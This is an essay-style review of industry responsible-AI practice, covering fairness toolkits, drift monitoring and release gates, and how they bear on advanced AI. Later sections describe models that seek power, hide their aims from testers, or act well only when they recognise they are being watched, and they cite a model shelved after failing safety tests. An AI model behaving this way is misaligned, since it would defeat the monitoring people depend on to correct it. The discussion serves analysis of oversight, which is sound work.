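*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of industry practitioners published from 2019 to August 2025. Interviews were the main method in 106 of them.

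Some of their findings support Kenthapadi. In the early studies, many practitioners did no fairness testing, and some discovered biases by accident or discussed them only informally. Studies since 2023 describe regular testing procedures and specialist jobs. Before 2022, many participants had never heard of the toolkits they were shown, but more recent participants use toolkits to audit products and adapt SHAP explanations for particular audiences. Practitioners say the tools save them from writing everything from scratch. Most comparisons over time involve different people, which makes the trend less certain, but 26 practitioners interviewed for one study in both 2020 and 2023 also saw a shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

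Other findings support the critics. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that practitioners lack the knowledge or training for the work. In one 2023 study, many participants ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to justify the model. Clarify's users could choose among its metrics in the same way. In another study, participants tried to remove bias by deleting the column for sex. Kenthapadi uses the example of zip codes to warn against this approach.

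More than 120 papers also describe weak support from employers. Teams responsible for this work are short of staff and often have to fit it into product teams' deadlines. Deng and colleagues add that toolkits focus too much on the outputs of finished models and neglect earlier stages, such as labelling data. This criticism applies less to Clarify, which can check a dataset before anyone trains a model on it.

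This matches the monitoring interviews by Shergadwala and colleagues, where fairness was a low priority. Regulation did motivate the interviewees, and Deng and colleagues report that staff elsewhere cite current and expected laws to persuade managers to pay for responsible AI.

Companies have also begun to involve more outsiders, though mostly late in development and through intermediaries such as user researchers. Besides the missing instructions that Wong and colleagues noticed, developers face other obstacles. Medical experts are expensive and busy, and privacy rules can prevent developers from showing them the data. Better toolkit guidance would remove neither obstacle, so the critics' own proposals for improving toolkits could also disappoint. Some researchers have proposed review boards with outside members, but such boards are rare and often lack clear authority.

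A problem that appears in 120 papers does not necessarily affect three-quarters of companies, and people who agree to an interview about responsible AI probably care about it more than their colleagues do. Only two of the studies included controlled experiments, and the review left out papers that evaluated tools without studying practitioners, so it cannot show whether toolkits make products fairer. Most of the studies also concern predictive models, such as those used for credit scoring, rather than generative AI.

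### Whether there is a gap to close

Both sides of this dispute tend to assume that companies have principles and need help putting them into practice. Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020) offered five explanations for the gap between principles and practice in *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, including that there are too many tools. Ruster and Davis (2025) doubt that "gap" is the right word in *The Gaps that Never Were*. In fieldwork with three start-ups, they found that principles and practices were intertwined and that the values behind them shifted over time.

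If that is true more widely, a team cannot choose its approach to fairness once, near the start, and leave engineers to carry it out. LinkedIn's move from equal opportunity in 2018 to predictive parity by 2023 fits this view. But three start-ups are a small sample, and in a small firm the same few people may write both the principles and the code. With Clarify, the two roles are separate, because the customers who set its fairness targets and the people who built it work for different companies.

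*Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026) makes the more useful argument that ethical concerns can get lost at several points and that each point needs its own remedy. If a team does not recognise that profiling people can harm them, for example, it should bring in affected communities while it is still defining the problem. A bias metric would be little help, because the team would not know what to measure.

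### Commercial interest

Kenthapadi had a commercial interest in monitoring during his Fiddler years, which is a reason to check what he wrote. Some of it, such as the promise to catch all bias before launch, does not hold up. But his commercial interest does not refute the rest, and models do degrade when the world changes.

Some of the critics also have ties to industry. Madaio worked at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft or its researchers contributed to seven of the 27 toolkits. The 2026 review has nine authors, five of whom work at Microsoft. Selbst co-wrote both that review and the paper on abstraction traps, so the two papers are not fully independent.

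Commercial interest probably has more influence on which problems get attention than on whether particular claims are true. A monitoring company earns money from problems that software can detect, but nothing when a team decides not to build a product or when employees organise to delay one.

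## How this view relates to concerns about advanced AI

A decision not to build also matters to people who worry about much more capable AI, because some of them doubt that any amount of monitoring could make it safe. The term "AI safety" covers both their concern with keeping people in control of systems that may outsmart them and companies' efforts to prevent harmful output from products, such as offensive chatbot replies. Kenthapadi has worked mainly on harmful output but has written a little about control.

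### What Kenthapadi has said

On his home page, Kenthapadi lists AI safety among his research interests and describes his work at Fiddler as covering safety and alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what people intend. One result of that work was Fiddler Auditor, an open-source library for testing large language models, the kind behind chatbots, before release.

In Fiddler AI's *Introducing Fiddler Auditor*, Kenthapadi and Amal Iyer explain how Auditor works. The user supplies a prompt and, if possible, the right answer. A second language model rewords the prompt in several ways without changing its meaning. Auditor sends every version to the model under test and scores how close the replies are to the right answer or, if the user has not given one, to each other. In the demonstration, an OpenAI model gave the desired answer to only one of five rewordings. A bank could test a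 customer chatbot this way to check that people who ask about early repayment in different words hear the same terms. But if the bank does not supply the right answer, a chatbot that quotes the same wrong terms every time would get a perfect score.

In his talks from this period, he also concentrated on products. The conference page *Krishnaram Kenthapadi* lists the concerns he planned to discuss in 2023 as poor interpretability, bias, privacy, misleading content and environmental impact. At a panel he moderated that year, transcribed in Fiddler AI's *Generative AI Meets Responsible AI*, he asked how soon machines might learn from a few examples, as people do, but his interest was in saving energy and data. A panellist, Ricardo Baeza-Yates, made the remarks about artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most tasks.

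The conference tutorial *Trustworthy Generative AI* (Kenthapadi, Lakkaraju and Rajani, 2023) went a little further. Most of its 161 slides cover robustness, privacy, copyright, bias, transparency and how the models work. But the part on red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses) includes a short list of "critical threat scenarios", in which models seek power, persuade people to do harm, or act in the physical world, for example by ordering chemicals online. The presenters considered testing for such scenarios an open problem. They did not mention extinction or loss of control, and the slides do not show which presenter wrote the list.

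Another slide contrasts two futures. In one, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic pursue artificial general intelligence and have ample resources for responsible AI. In the other, businesses use smaller, specialised models, and tools for responsible AI and monitoring are important. Fiddler sold such tools to businesses, which may help explain why Kenthapadi wrote so little about the problems of the big laboratories.

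Kenthapadi, Sameki and Taly come closest to the concern about control in *Grounding and Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2024). Their section on safety and alignment is mostly about toxic, violent and offensive output, which developers can reduce by cleaning the training data, penalising bad responses during training and filtering what remains. But they also observe that current alignment methods depend on people supervising the model, which would stop being feasible once AI systems became smarter than people. Elsewhere they want safeguards to work in deployment as well as in evaluation, and cite research on deceptive models. They expect new risks as the most advanced systems gain tools, memory and better planning.

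The word "existential" also appears in their survey, but as part of the name of a category of harm that Microsoft introduced after its Bing chatbot behaved unexpectedly with a journalist. There it presumably refers to a chatbot talking about its own existence, not to the end of humanity.

Kenthapadi does not estimate in any of these works how likely AI is to escape human control or cause extinction. He was speaking mostly to people with products to launch, so the omission does not show that he rejects the concern. The talks and papers date from 2023 and 2024, and he may have said more since.

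### One discipline or two

The 2024 survey puts toxic replies and smarter-than-human AI in the same section, as if they were the same kind of problem. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) take a similar view in *AI Safety for Everyone*, where they regard AI safety as a continuation of safety engineering in fields such as aviation and medicine. They reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted them by the risk each addressed. The most common was noisy or unusual data, followed by lack of monitoring, which covers both privacy and explainability. The rarest was undesirable behaviour, which includes the few papers on superintelligence and extinction. Without dismissing those dangers, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worry that if AI safety becomes synonymous with extinction, people who doubt that risk will avoid the field or resist safety measures that would be worthwhile anyway.

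The review shows that many researchers work on ordinary failures, but its method favoured that result. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", which brought in many technical papers on messy data, although they screened out papers with no stated safety purpose. They ended the search in November 2023 and left out online forums and most preprints and company reports, where much of the work on controlling advanced AI appears. Counting papers also doesn't show whether methods that work for one problem will work for the other.

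The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky consider advanced AI a different kind of problem. Roytburg and Miller (2025) summarise their arguments in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. Bostrom holds that superintelligence could turn out so well or so badly that alignment research must come first. Yudkowsky holds that any superintelligence built with current methods would be uncontrollable and would cause human extinction. Some industry leaders share the general worry. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 others signed a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023).

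Kenthapadi's lifecycle depends on developers being able to correct a system after it fails, and if these concerns are right, advanced AI could take that ability away. A bank can withdraw a bad credit model, compensate the people it wrongly refused and train a better one, because the bank stays in charge throughout. The "improve" stage of Model Performance Management uses the failures that monitoring finds, but developers would never reach that stage with a system that could stop them from correcting it.

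Much therefore depends on whether smaller failures will come before catastrophic ones. If models try to deceive their testers before they can do it well, engineers can learn from those attempts, much as aviation engineers learn from near misses. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's comparison is fairly sound in that case, but it is much less reassuring if a model can hide its aims until it is hard to stop.

### Whether distant risks draw attention from present harm

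Other critics object mainly to the priorities. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter urging laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Timnit Gebru, who also co-wrote *Gender Shades*, and her co-authors on the 2021 paper rejected the letter. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* argues that the harms of AI are already real and result from what people and corporations do, and that regulators should focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. Margaret Mitchell, another co-author, called ignoring active harms a "privilege" in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

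The argument was still current in late 2025. As Roytburg and Miller describe it, talent, money and attention are limited, so focusing on speculative dangers delays justice for people whom AI already harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) object on more tactical grounds. They want the public to press for better governance of AI, and they argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have failed to achieve this. Based partly on message tests with 1,063 people, they conclude that job losses, mental health problems and strained relationships raise more concern.

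In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the argument in three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Some participants read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The catastrophic headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In one experiment, readers of those headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and a larger follow-up found no such drop.

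Frightening headlines probably don't reduce people's concern about bias, at least in the short term. But the critics' main complaint is about funding, researchers' careers and legislators' time, and a survey of people's opinions after they read five headlines can't measure those.

Safety and ethics researchers do seem to work largely apart. Roytburg and Miller studied 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, using keywords to classify each paper as safety (topics such as loss of control), ethics (topics such as fairness and accountability) or a mixture of the two. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same camp. If authors had chosen collaborators without regard to camp, the figure would have been about half.

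The 83.1% figure probably overstates the divide. Roytburg and Miller counted 51% of those authors as having a mixed record. Yet their published figures, including 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers, are exactly consistent with there being no mixed authors. In that case, 46.9% of collaborations would be within safety, 36.2% within ethics and 16.9% between the two. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have either left the mixed authors out of this calculation or assigned each to a side. They also counted joint papers, not citations, so researchers may read the other camp's work more than they contribute to it.

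Roytburg and Miller's finding that a few people connect the two camps calls for similar caution. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, but the figure was still 53% when they shuffled the labels at random.

Some prominent people cooperate across the divide. The senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* include both Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote a 2017 paper on human-like biases in language data. Kenthapadi, whose interests include both fairness and AI safety, would probably count as mixed.

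### Which practices carry over

Developers of advanced models already use some of the practices that Kenthapadi recommends. The clearest example is the release gate, a set of tests that a model must pass before launch. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The company had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, and the model could do more complex tasks with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). The Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* reports that the model also fell short of the company's standards for alignment.

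This is mild evidence that some alignment failures show up early enough for engineers to act, although nobody can count the failures that tests miss. The gate also worked because someone at OpenAI had the authority to cancel a launch, and critics say a toolkit cannot give a junior engineer that authority. But OpenAI was judging its own model against a standard it had set itself.

A release gate also does little for safety inside the company. This hardly matters for a credit model, because it isn't used to decide loans until launch. But a model that might act against its developers' wishes could do so during training or internal use, so they need controls well before release.

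Explanation carries over only in part. SHAP might show which words in a prompt most affected a reply, but not whether the model has a hidden aim. Asking the model doesn't help much either. In the 2023 tutorial, Kenthapadi and colleagues called language models' explanations of their own answers highly unreliable, because changing something the explanation never mentioned could drastically change the answer. Researchers can also study a model's internal activity directly. One method in the tutorial records how strongly a single neuron, one of the model's small computing units, reacts to different pieces of text. A second language model then uses the texts and this record to describe in words what the neuron responds to. The presenters warned that these descriptions capture only correlations, that some neurons may have no short description, and that researchers had not yet thoroughly checked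 whether the descriptions were correct.

Drift monitoring still makes sense for a company that builds on someone else's model. Kenthapadi and colleagues warned in the tutorial that a vendor can change the model behind an unchanged interface, so a bank's chatbot might start to answer differently although the bank had changed nothing. They recommended converting prompts and replies into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and watching for shifts. This monitoring works only if the model behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. A model capable enough to recognise when people are testing or watching it could behave well then and differently at other times, and the readings would look normal.

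Closer monitoring would require access that most businesses don't have. In the 2024 survey, Kenthapadi and colleagues called for methods that track a model's internal activity and changes to its weights (the numbers it learns in training), but noted that vendors' interfaces did not provide this information. A bank that rents a model can compare its inputs and outputs, but has to rely on the developer to examine its internal activity and weights.
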